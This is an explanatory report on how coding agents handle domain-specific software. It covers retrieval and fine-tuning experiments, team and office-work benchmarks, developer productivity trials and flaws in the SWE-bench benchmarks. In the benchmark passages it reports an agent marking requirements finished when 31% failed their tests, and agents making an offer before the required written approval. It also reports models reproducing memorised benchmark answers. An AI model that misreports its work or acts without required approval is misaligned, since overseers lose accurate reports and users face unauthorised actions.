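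All 11 frameworks are for AI tasks such as training models, building agents and controlling robots, so the low scores may reflect a difficult subject as well as unfamiliar libraries. The frameworks also come with good documentation, which many companies' internal libraries lack.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Companies commonly try to give a model local knowledge through retrieval or fine-tuning. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt without changing the model. Jiang and colleagues split each framework's files into functions and classes, searched these for words from the name and parameters of the function the model had to write, and added the five best matches to the prompt.

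Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new material, which changes its weights. The researchers joined all of a framework's files into one long text and trained the model to predict each next token. They also tried LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights W fixed and learns a small correction:

W_new = W + s·BA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. With the width of 16 that the researchers used, B and A together have only 128,000.

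A further method, kNN-LM, stores the model's internal state at each point in the documents, together with the token that came next. When the model writes code, the method finds the most similar stored states and mixes their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

p(token) = λ·p_stored(token) + (1 − λ)·p_model(token)

Suppose the hotel group's function is called `group_price`, but `get_price` is a more common name. The model gives `group_price` a probability of 0.1 and `get_price` 0.7, while the stored examples give them 0.9 and 0. With λ = 0.25, `get_price` still has the higher combined probability, at 0.525 to 0.3. With λ = 0.5, `group_price` has the higher one, at 0.5 to 0.35. But a higher λ also makes the model copy the stored examples where they do not fit.

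The researchers tested these methods on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model with only 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Functions solved | Test average | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 7.5% | 15.5% | 19.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.5% | 13.4% | 29.7% |
| LoRA | 6.5% | 13.0% | 26.7% |
| Retrieval | 7.4% | 18.9% | 30.3% |
| kNN-LM | 6.0% | 13.3% | 25.4% |

Every method improved the answers to the multiple-choice questions, but none raised the share of functions the model solved. The small model seems to have learned facts about the frameworks but not how to program with them. This comparison is rough because the questions and the functions concern different frameworks.

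Some variations did slightly better. Searching by meaning instead of by shared words raised the share of functions solved to 8.8%. Fine-tuning on pairs of requirements and matching code, instead of raw files, raised it to 8.9%. With ten attempts at each function, the model solved 14.5% of functions at least once with retrieval and 8.4% without, so the retrieved text sometimes contained what the model needed.

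A search based on a function's name can easily miss the relevant rule. Searching for `send_reminder`, for example, would probably find other code about reminders but not the page that explains a booking's status codes.

Fine-tuned models tended to do worse on frameworks with more material, while retrieval was largely unaffected. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on one framework and then on another from a different field, its success rate on the first fell from 7.1% to 3.6%. There was no such drop when the second framework came from the same field.

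These results do not show that retrieval and fine-tuning fail in general. *DomAgent* (2026) reports a large gain, also with a small model, on industrial programming tasks from six specialised domains. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.62% alone and 96.64% with a system that retrieves from a collection of solved cases and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. GPT-4o scored 71.22% without that system. A small model can evidently use retrieved material well in some conditions. The solved cases may have closely resembled the new tasks, as they often would in a company that writes many similar programs.

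### Letting the agent look for itself

Agents made better use of the same documents if the model was strong enough. Jiang and colleagues let three harnesses search each project and its framework's documents, write code and run it. The table shows the share of functions solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Set-up | Reinforcement learning | Building agents | Document search | Making models faster | Average |
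|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 7.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| OpenHands | 10.9% | 17.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| SWE-Agent | 9.1% | 28.9% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| Claude Code | 13.6% | 38.5% | 62.5% | 22.2% | 34.2% |

On average, Claude Code solved more than five times as many functions as the model alone. It also used about 620,000 tokens per function, compared with fewer than 2,000 for the model alone. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from reading the documents and how much from running the code.

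The average exaggerates Claude Code's lead because it weights the four fields equally. Document search may have only eight functions, since its scores are all multiples of 12.5%. Without that field, Claude Code's average would be 24.8%.

The tools did not help a weaker model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved 5.2% of the functions on its own, 4.5% in SWE-Agent and 3.6% in OpenHands. It often repeated the same searches or lost track of what it was supposed to write. Similarly, the weaker agents in the Brainfuck experiments could not build the tools they needed.

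In the same study, Claude Code also wrote whole projects with VeRL, a framework for reinforcement learning. It reproduced the overall structure well, but parts that were correct individually did not work together because their data formats or settings did not match. Much of what the agent lacked was knowledge of how the framework behaves when it runs, which is hard to learn by reading files one at a time.

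Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer agents would probably score higher, so the results are better evidence about methods than about current ability. They suggest that a company should let a capable agent read and run its code before paying to fine-tune a small model.

### Company models and old languages

A very large company can train its own model. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes an international technology company that built a coding model with 92 billion parameters. More than 100,000 of its developers use the model through various coding agents.

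The company's products differ in language, structure and conventions, so training data that help one team may be useless or harmful to another. Before adding a new dataset, the engineers check whether it improves the intended skill, whether the model gets worse at anything else, and whether the gain holds in a different harness. These checks address the kind of forgetting that Jiang and colleagues measured. A fine-tuned model also needs further training whenever the rules change, while with retrieval somebody only has to update the document.

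Old business software often depends on knowledge specific to the company and is written in a language that is rare in public code. The best-known example is COBOL, which dates from 1959 and still runs in many banks and government offices. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found that many widely used code models could not write COBOL programs that ran. Programs written by models with additional COBOL training compiled and passed tests much more often.

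The study lists program structure, formatting rules and data layout among the difficulties. For example, a COBOL program can define a price as `PIC 9(5)V99`, which means five digits before the decimal point and two after. The file does not store the decimal point, so a price of €123.45 appears as 0012345. A programmer who reads the file without that definition could mistake the price for €12,345.

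A model can learn this notation in training, because COBOL manuals are public, but not why one bank adds a day's interest to accounts opened before a certain merger. The study's tasks for translating programs between Java and COBOL come from HumanEval and contain no such rules, so an agent could do well on them and still misunderstand a bank's own system.

### A new employee with 26 colleagues

In many companies, nobody has written all the requirements in one place. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents in this situation with 101 assignments, each from a different real software project, across 11 programming languages and 12 application domains. The agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only certain things. It has to find out what to build, resolve contradictions between sources, write the code and test it.

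Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the starting instructions average just over 200 words. The rest of the information is in documents, chats, a project board and old code reviews, or is known to about six colleagues per assignment. The agent has eight hours. The assignments are large, with reference solutions that add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

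The main score uses fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the change and should pass after it. An assignment is complete only if all its tests pass.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed, of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

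Scattered knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle to completing assignments. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra every requirement at the start, it passed nearly 79% of the tests, about 16 points more than before, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at eight. Seed Evolving also gained about 16 points without completing more assignments.

This is surprising even for such a strict measure. If each assignment had five or six independent requirements and the agent met each one 63% of the time, it would complete between 6% and 10% of assignments, close to the actual result. Meeting each requirement 79% of the time should raise that to between 24% and 31%. Since it did not rise at all, most assignments probably contained at least one requirement that the agent failed to meet for some other reason. In the scientific repair tasks, too, most failures remained even with explanations.

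A closer look at Opus 5.5 shows where its work went wrong:

- On average, it sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for the matter, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.
- In 450 cases a colleague asked it to wait, and in 153 of them it never followed up.
- Among the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the agent knew the requirement.
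- It reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests.

Opus 5.5 usually identified the right person to ask, but it had more trouble keeping track of many requirements over a long job. A human newcomer might handle this with a checklist. A company could partly address the problem by having a separate program compare the agent's list of finished work with the test results.

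GPT-5.6 Terra played the colleagues, and real colleagues might answer more vaguely or reply without a reminder. The assignments are also much larger than a typical change to a booking system, so the 8% is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed with a small change.

Old records do not fully replace colleagues either. *Take It From Here* (2026) tested whether agents could take over a project using its history. GPT-6 Astra found 92% of the relevant evidence, but only 23% of the material it selected was relevant. GPT-6 Sol identified 68% of the requirements but scored 0.27 out of 1 for recovering their exact settings.

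Agents also lost details they had already found. In one project, Opus 5.5 correctly noted that a part needed eight mounting holes of a given size. After a new request that did not affect the holes, it left them out of the updated plan. In a company's software, an agent might similarly retain the rule that discounts have a limit but lose the amount.

### What does status code 7 mean?

Imagine that the hotel group asks an agent to email a reminder to every guest who still has an unpaid balance three days before arrival. Each booking has a status from 1 to 7, and no file explains the numbers. A search of the code finds this line in the program that prints invoices:

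`if booking.status == 7: continue`

The line makes the program skip bookings with status 7. The database also has no payment records for past guests with this status, although the front desk checked them out normally. The agent can infer that these guests do not pay the hotel in the usual way. They might be staff, guests with vouchers, or business travellers whose employers pay later.

If the agent finds a voucher number in most of these bookings, the meaning of the code is fairly certain. But the number doesn't show whether the voucher covers the whole bill. If vouchers pay for the room but not for breakfast, some of these guests still owe money for breakfast and should get a reminder. The clerks know what vouchers cover, but the agent can't work it out from the invoicing software, because the hotel may charge for breakfast at the desk.

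The agent can find out whether the uncertainty matters by making two lists of recipients, one with the status 7 bookings and one without. If the lists are identical, the question can wait. If they differ by 40 guests, the agent has to guess or ask. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)·L > c,

where p is the probability that the agent's guess is right, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of the question. Suppose the agent is 90% sure, and each mistaken email takes a clerk ten minutes to sort out. A wrong guess then costs 400 minutes, so the expected loss is 40 minutes. A question that takes a clerk two minutes is clearly worth asking. It should be specific: 40 guests with unpaid balances have status 7, and the invoice program skips them, so do they still owe anything?

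The calculation depends on the agent estimating its own uncertainty realistically. An overconfident agent that was 99.9% sure would expect to lose only 0.4 minutes, so it would send the emails without asking.

### Agents rarely ask the right question

Tests outside programming suggest that agents often miss such cases. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their wishes unsaid. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time, Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

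Even when the agent asked about a missing requirement on an information task, it eventually met it in only 10 of 33 cases. This was partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task.

An agent can also fail to ask for approval even when its own files contain the rule requiring it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 workdays of ordinary office tasks in simulated organisations. In one case, a television station has to move a programme, which displaces an advertiser's airtime. The agent has the advertiser's contract, which makes clear that it may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent tested, got this right on one attempt and offered the slot too early on two others. In one of those, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had already received the email.

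On office tasks, agents passed 92.8% of the checks that tested technical work and 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. More reasoning reduced omissions of required actions by 30%, but reduced actions the agents should not have taken by only 10%. This suggests that agents working on a company's software may be more likely to make an unauthorised change than to leave out a requested one, although the tasks involved no programming.

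People find this part of the work difficult too. When 54 professionals did the same workdays, the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, such as keeping a confidence.

The strongest models can get good results from written procedures, but a handbook is of limited use to weaker agents. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 workdays with a company handbook, nine business systems and 15 colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays without breaking a rule, and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

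To keep the test fair, Barres and colleagues count a failure only if the agent could have learned the rule from its surroundings. Real companies also have rules that an agent couldn't discover this way. The hotel's clerks might have a rule against emailing guests of one travel agency because its owner once complained. Nothing in the code or the database would make an agent doubt that those guests should get a reminder, so it would have no reason to ask. A clerk who reads the list of recipients before the emails go out could still catch the mistake.

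## Do developers' productivity gains differ by kind of software?

Developers probably gain most from AI on simple work in new projects and least on complex work in old ones. How much the subject of the software matters is still unknown, because none of the main studies of developers compared CRUD applications with subject-matter-heavy systems. Some compared work by complexity, project age or programming language, and others did not compare kinds of work at all.

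A developer's productivity gain also differs from an agent's score. An agent that fails a task may still save the developer an hour by finding the right file. If an agent completes the task but writes 2,000 new lines, someone may have to spend an hour reading them before trusting them.

### Company code up to early 2025

A Stanford University group led by Yegor Denisov-Blanch made the broadest comparison. The group's data come mostly from private repositories and cover more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies, according to AI Engineer's *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, an account of his 2025 talk. The productivity results use data up to the first quarter of 2025, before Claude Code's general release, so they reflect an earlier generation of tools.

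The group wanted to measure useful functionality instead of lines of code. Having 10 to 15 experts rate every change for its quality and the effort it required would be ideal but too slow, so the researchers built a model that predicts the experts' ratings from each commit (a recorded bundle of changes). The slides for Denisov-Blanch's *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* give a correlation above 0.85 between the model's ratings and the experts'.

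The method treats changes to recently written code as rework. If a developer uses AI to add a cancellation page to the hotel's booking system on Monday and repairs its refund calculation on Thursday, that counts as two commits, but the second only fixes the first. The group estimates that AI raised apparent output by 30–40% and that rework reduced the net gain to about 15–20%. At one company, developers submitted 14% more pull requests (proposed changes for colleagues to review), but useful output rose by only 1% and rework grew to 2.6 times its earlier level.

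The table shows estimated gains in productivity. The first two rows come from 136 teams at 27 companies.

| Kind of work | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New project (greenfield) | 30–40% | 10–15% |
| Existing project (brownfield) | 15–20% | 0–10% |
| Popular language, such as Python or Java | 20–25% | 10–15% |
| Less popular language, such as COBOL or Haskell | 0–5% | −5% to 5% |

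A 40-hour job takes about 30 hours with a productivity gain of 35%, and 38 hours with a gain of 5%. Productivity gains were smaller for complex work in new projects than for simple work in old ones, so complexity seems to matter at least as much as a project's age.

Denisov-Blanch calls these figures rough guidelines. Two slides in the same presentation give different figures for simple greenfield work, 30–35% and 35–40%. Results also varied widely between teams, and some lost productivity. He showed a curve on which gains shrink as a codebase grows from a thousand lines to ten million, but he labelled it illustrative, so it is a hypothesis rather than a measurement.

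None of the four rows separates the effect of subject matter from other factors. The hotel's VAT rule takes only a few lines, so a model that rates code changes might well class it as simple. In the language rows, the age and company-specific rules of a typical COBOL system could also reduce the gain.

### Slower on projects they knew well

From February to June 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial, which gives stronger evidence about cause but covers a much narrower group of developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

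Developers listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take. The computer equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, nobody could look more productive by splitting one task into three. With AI allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

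In the trial, developers took 19% more time with AI (S = 0.19), after adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. At 19%, a task that takes 120 minutes without AI takes about 143 with it. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found some evidence for five:

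- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it did not help.
- They already knew the projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked local knowledge of the project.

AI slowed developers more on the kinds of tasks they knew well. On unfamiliar tasks, it could help a great deal. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (small programs that run automatically when code changes) estimated that AI saved three hours. The researchers warn that comparisons between such small groups of tasks are only suggestive.

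An earlier trial had the opposite result. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the task probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. The difference between routine and difficult software may not explain the opposite results, because the 2023 task was also new and small, nobody had years of experience with the code, and the tool was different.

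METR's trial cannot fill that gap, because it included few if any CRUD applications. None of the 11 projects it names is mainly a CRUD application, though three others are anonymous. The named projects include a compiler for Haskell, a JavaScript math library and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The trial also has too few tasks per project to compare projects with one another. For scikit-learn, it has four tasks with AI and seven without.

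### A browser engine in JavaScript

One participant, Domenic, maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has just over a million lines of code. The work is difficult mainly because jsdom must match detailed public standards, a kind of difficulty Brooks called conformity. Those standards are already almost computer code, so a language model should be well suited to translating them.

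The results were poor in the spring of 2025. One task involved CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Older kinds of CSS rule each have a numbered constant in the browser's programming interface, but newer kinds do not. When Domenic asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to add layers, one of the newer kinds, the model included a nonexistent constant with the value 16. It kept including the constant even when told that the standard had none. The model followed an old pattern from its training instead of the standard, much as models fell back on the old syntax of SysML.

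Testing whether layers work might not reveal the extra constant. Only someone who knows the standard would notice it, and that person could probably have written the few lines without help.

The agent had more trouble with jsdom's house style than with the web standards. Tests in jsdom must link to the problem they cover and reproduce the user's report exactly. The agent ignored both conventions, although neighbouring folders had many examples. Writing one large batch of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the estimated hour. Domenic, the maintainer, cautions against drawing strong conclusions from single tasks, because some took longer than estimated and others took less time, both with and without AI. Domenic adds that such lapses of style would hardly matter in a new or throwaway project.

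So part of this slowdown came from maintaining an old project to a high standard, whatever the software was for. A developer maintaining a booking system with conventions built up over ten years could have had the same slowdown.

### A second trial with missing tasks

METR began another experiment in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. By its February update (METR, 2026), it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The last column of the table below converts METR's time figures into work done per hour.

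| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent change in work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

The signs are easy to misread because sources use opposite conventions. METR reports "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means tasks took less time, but a reader could take a negative speedup for a slowdown. Domenic gives the first trial's interval as roughly −40% to −2%, where the minus sign means tasks took longer. Other accounts get the sign right but treat the figure as a firm finding, although both new intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that announce an 18% productivity boost, because METR itself considers the data unreliable.

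The main problem was selection bias. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An experiment can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other five. AI therefore reduces the total for all ten from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer submits only one of the tasks that AI speeds up and all five of the others, the total falls from 24 hours to 21, and the experiment finds a saving of 12.5%.

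METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the true speed-up. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

The new recruits came from a wider range of projects than the returning developers, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. They appeared to save less time with AI, 4% against 18%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI helped more on smaller, newer projects. This is weak evidence against that usual pattern, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the two groups may have withheld different tasks from the study. The estimates also compare groups of developers rather than kinds of repository.

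Task selection would also make differences in productivity gains between kinds of software look smaller than they are. If AI helps most with routine tasks, developers are most likely to keep those tasks out of the experiment.

Surveying developers avoids the problem of missing tasks but again relies on their perceptions. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time it saved them. Value and time saved can differ because people use AI for things they would never have made by hand. Respondents reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to O'Reilly. Such answers may be a poor measure of actual output. When the Stanford group asked 43 engineers to rate their own productivity, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with the group's measurements.

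### Many more commits, few more releases

By 2026, the clearest evidence of large gains came from public code, but the gains were smaller at stages closer to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows how much each kind of tool raised activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

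| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

The column totals are the paper's main results. Together, the three generations of tools raised commits by about 180%, the number of projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%. A release is a version packaged for people to use, so it is the closest of the three to a finished product.

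The gain in releases, 20% overall, differed by tool. It was 29% for developers who adopted Claude Code, but close to zero for those who adopted Copilot's agent or Codex. Different people chose each tool, so these differences may be due as much to the developers as to the tools.

The commit figures average each person's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as full-time ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

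Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains. Someone still has to review the code, decide what belongs together and prepare the release. In their model, if AI multiplies the code reaching one stage by A while human effort at that stage stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how strongly the stage depends on incoming code. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in code raises output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3.

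With θ at 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because reviewers couldn't keep up. In practice, developers would spend some of the time they saved on reviewing, so the real ceiling should be higher.

This suggests that subject matter could affect gains even if agents wrote all code equally well. Anyone at the hotel can try out a new booking form, but a tax adviser has to approve the VAT rule. If θ were, for illustration, 0.5 for the form and 0.2 for the tax rule, unlimited code would raise output by at most 26% and 8%, respectively. Nobody has measured θ for different kinds of software. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer expects AI to clear many of the remaining bottlenecks, except where a process depends on technical or institutional knowledge.

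Other figures also show code increasing more than finished work. CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests, analysed 28 million of its customers' runs. O'Reilly reports that the number of runs rose by 59%, while activity on the main version of the code fell by 7% for the median team. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in app stores but no increase in their total use during the first three months.

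Raw code counts can therefore exaggerate progress, but they are still some evidence of it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of a researcher there. The estimate assumes that new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

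The GitHub study measures output in public repositories, so it leaves out companies' internal software, which includes many routine business applications. It also does not compare web applications with scientific packages. Its results show that gains depend on the stage of work and on the developer, but they do not show whether gains depend on the software's subject matter.

### Properties that change together

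None of these studies randomised the kind of software, and its other properties are correlated. Old projects are usually large, and large projects have more conventions and tend to have expert maintainers. A chemistry package may have all of these properties as well as a difficult subject, while the booking system in a typical demonstration has none of them.

Of these factors, developers' expertise is the easiest to mistake for an effect of subject matter. The maintainer of a specialised library may gain little from AI because they have little left to look up, while a chemist who programs only occasionally might gain a lot when working on the same library. Less active developers on GitHub gained more from AI, and developers in METR's first trial were slowed down less on unfamiliar tasks. Both findings fit this explanation, though neither tests it directly.

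The wider literature does not separate these influences. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, though a single study typically used about five. The studies did not examine confounding factors systematically, and results based on opinion were more favourable than objective ones. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that experiments with individual developers building new software still dominate the field. It examines a project on existing software in a regulated company, but a single case cannot show which property of the project affected the results.

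A trial could isolate the effect of subject matter by having the same developers work in one existing booking system, on pairs of tasks of similar length that they knew equally well. In each pair, one task would change a form and the other a tax rule, and each task would be randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. If AI cut the average form task from 120 minutes to 60 and the average tax task from 120 to 96, the savings would be 50% and 20%, and the 30-point gap would be an estimate of the effect of subject matter. A tax expert would have to check the finished code before anyone compared the times, because a developer could finish sooner by accepting a wrong VAT rate instead of looking up the law.

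## What does a coding benchmark say about domains it did not test?

A coding benchmark's score directly measures performance only on that benchmark's mix of tasks. The score can still help predict results in other domains, because a much stronger model tends to do better at most kinds of programming. It is a poor guide to which of two models will do better in those domains when their scores are close, or when one model's developer has trained it for that kind of test.

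### One agent, two scores

An overall score is a weighted average:

S = Σ w_d p_d

Here w_d is the share of tasks that come from domain d, and p_d is the agent's success rate in that domain. Suppose an agent solves 90% of routine tasks and 40% of specialised ones. If 80% of a benchmark's tasks are routine and the rest are specialised, the agent scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If only 30% are routine, the same agent scores 55%.

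The overall score isn't enough to calculate the separate success rates on routine and specialised tasks. A score of 80% on the first mix could also come from an agent that solves every routine task and no specialised ones, or from one that solves 75% of the routine tasks and all the specialised ones.

A benchmark score would be the same whatever the agent could do in the domains the benchmark leaves out. Suppose 80% of a company's work is routine, an agent solves 90% of that, and nobody has tested it on the rest. The agent's success rate on all the work could be anywhere from 72%, if it fails every untested task, to 92%, if it solves them all. To narrow that range, the company has to test the agent on the remaining work or find evidence that success on the routine work predicts success on the rest.

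### What SWE-bench Verified contains

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of coding agents. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) lists how many of the benchmark's 500 tasks come from each of 12 Python projects. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports how many of each project's tasks had tests that its researchers could make stricter.

| Project | Purpose | Tasks | Share | Tasks with tests made stricter |
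|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Web framework | 231 | 46.2% | 44.2% |
| SymPy | Symbolic mathematics | 75 | 15.0% | 45.3% |
| Sphinx | Documentation | 44 | 8.8% | 79.5% |
| Matplotlib | Charts | 34 | 6.8% | 64.7% |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 32 | 6.4% | 28.1% |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 22 | 4.4% | 81.8% |
| xarray | Tables of scientific data | 22 | 4.4% | 40.9% |
| pytest | Software testing | 19 | 3.8% | 47.4% |
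| Pylint | Code checking | 10 | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Requests | Web requests | 8 | 1.6% | 62.5% |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 2 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Flask | Web framework | 1 | 0.2% | 100% |

Nearly half the tasks come from Django, which *FEA-Bench* (2025) classes as internet software, but none come from a CRUD application. The Django tasks repair the framework itself. In one, the agent has to stop Django from accepting usernames that end with a line break. Maintaining a famous public library is different from building a booking form or changing a hotel group's private code. None of the tasks involve chip designs, firmware or companies' internal systems.

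The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% are bug fixes and only 9% are feature requests. Engineers estimated that 39% would take someone who knows the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% up to an hour. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) found that many of the projects' own rules for contributors never applied to these tasks. In one category, agents' changes triggered only two of SymPy's 27 rules.

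Success rates vary less between projects than task counts do. Shepard and Albrecht ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, four times on the whole benchmark. Without extra guidance, it solved 27.7% of the Django tasks and 23.5% of the others. Because these rates are so close, reducing Django's share to a tenth of the tasks would lower the model's score only from 25.5% to about 24%.

*SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) reports results for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related selection. The model solved 11 of 17 tasks in Django (65%) and 16 of 33 outside it (48%), including 7 of 12 in SymPy and 1 of 4 in Astropy. With so few tasks, the gap between Django and the rest could easily be chance.

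Changing the type of task within a project has a much larger effect. *FeatureBench* (2026) tests agents on building complete features, some in the same projects. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed none of the features in Astropy or SymPy and 10% of those in Sphinx. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was about 81%. The features were far larger than the bug fixes, so some of the gap may come from having to write more code rather than from the type of task. Still, success at fixing bugs in SymPy is weak evidence that an agent can add features to it.

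### Why OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that many tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the task did not mention. A Pylint task, for example, could be solved in several ways, but its tests required a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task did not describe, as in a SymPy task that described one fault but had tests for three.

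The 59.4% applies only to the tasks reviewed, which the reviewers had chosen because a strong model found them difficult. Still, it amounts to 82 tasks, so the error rate across all 500 is at least 16%. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated it at 5–10%.

For the second problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task over up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair to Django's username rule, including the line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from an Astropy repair word for word. GPT-5.2 also showed signs of recall while solving tasks. One Django task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1.

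The two problems reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that is unfair to models that haven't. It loses that advantage on private code, which most programmers work on.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, which has longer tasks from more varied projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

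An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). They found overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, all of which can make correct solutions fail. They also found tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed.

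*SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews come closer to this range if we leave out tasks whose main flaw was weak tests, giving 23% and 25%.

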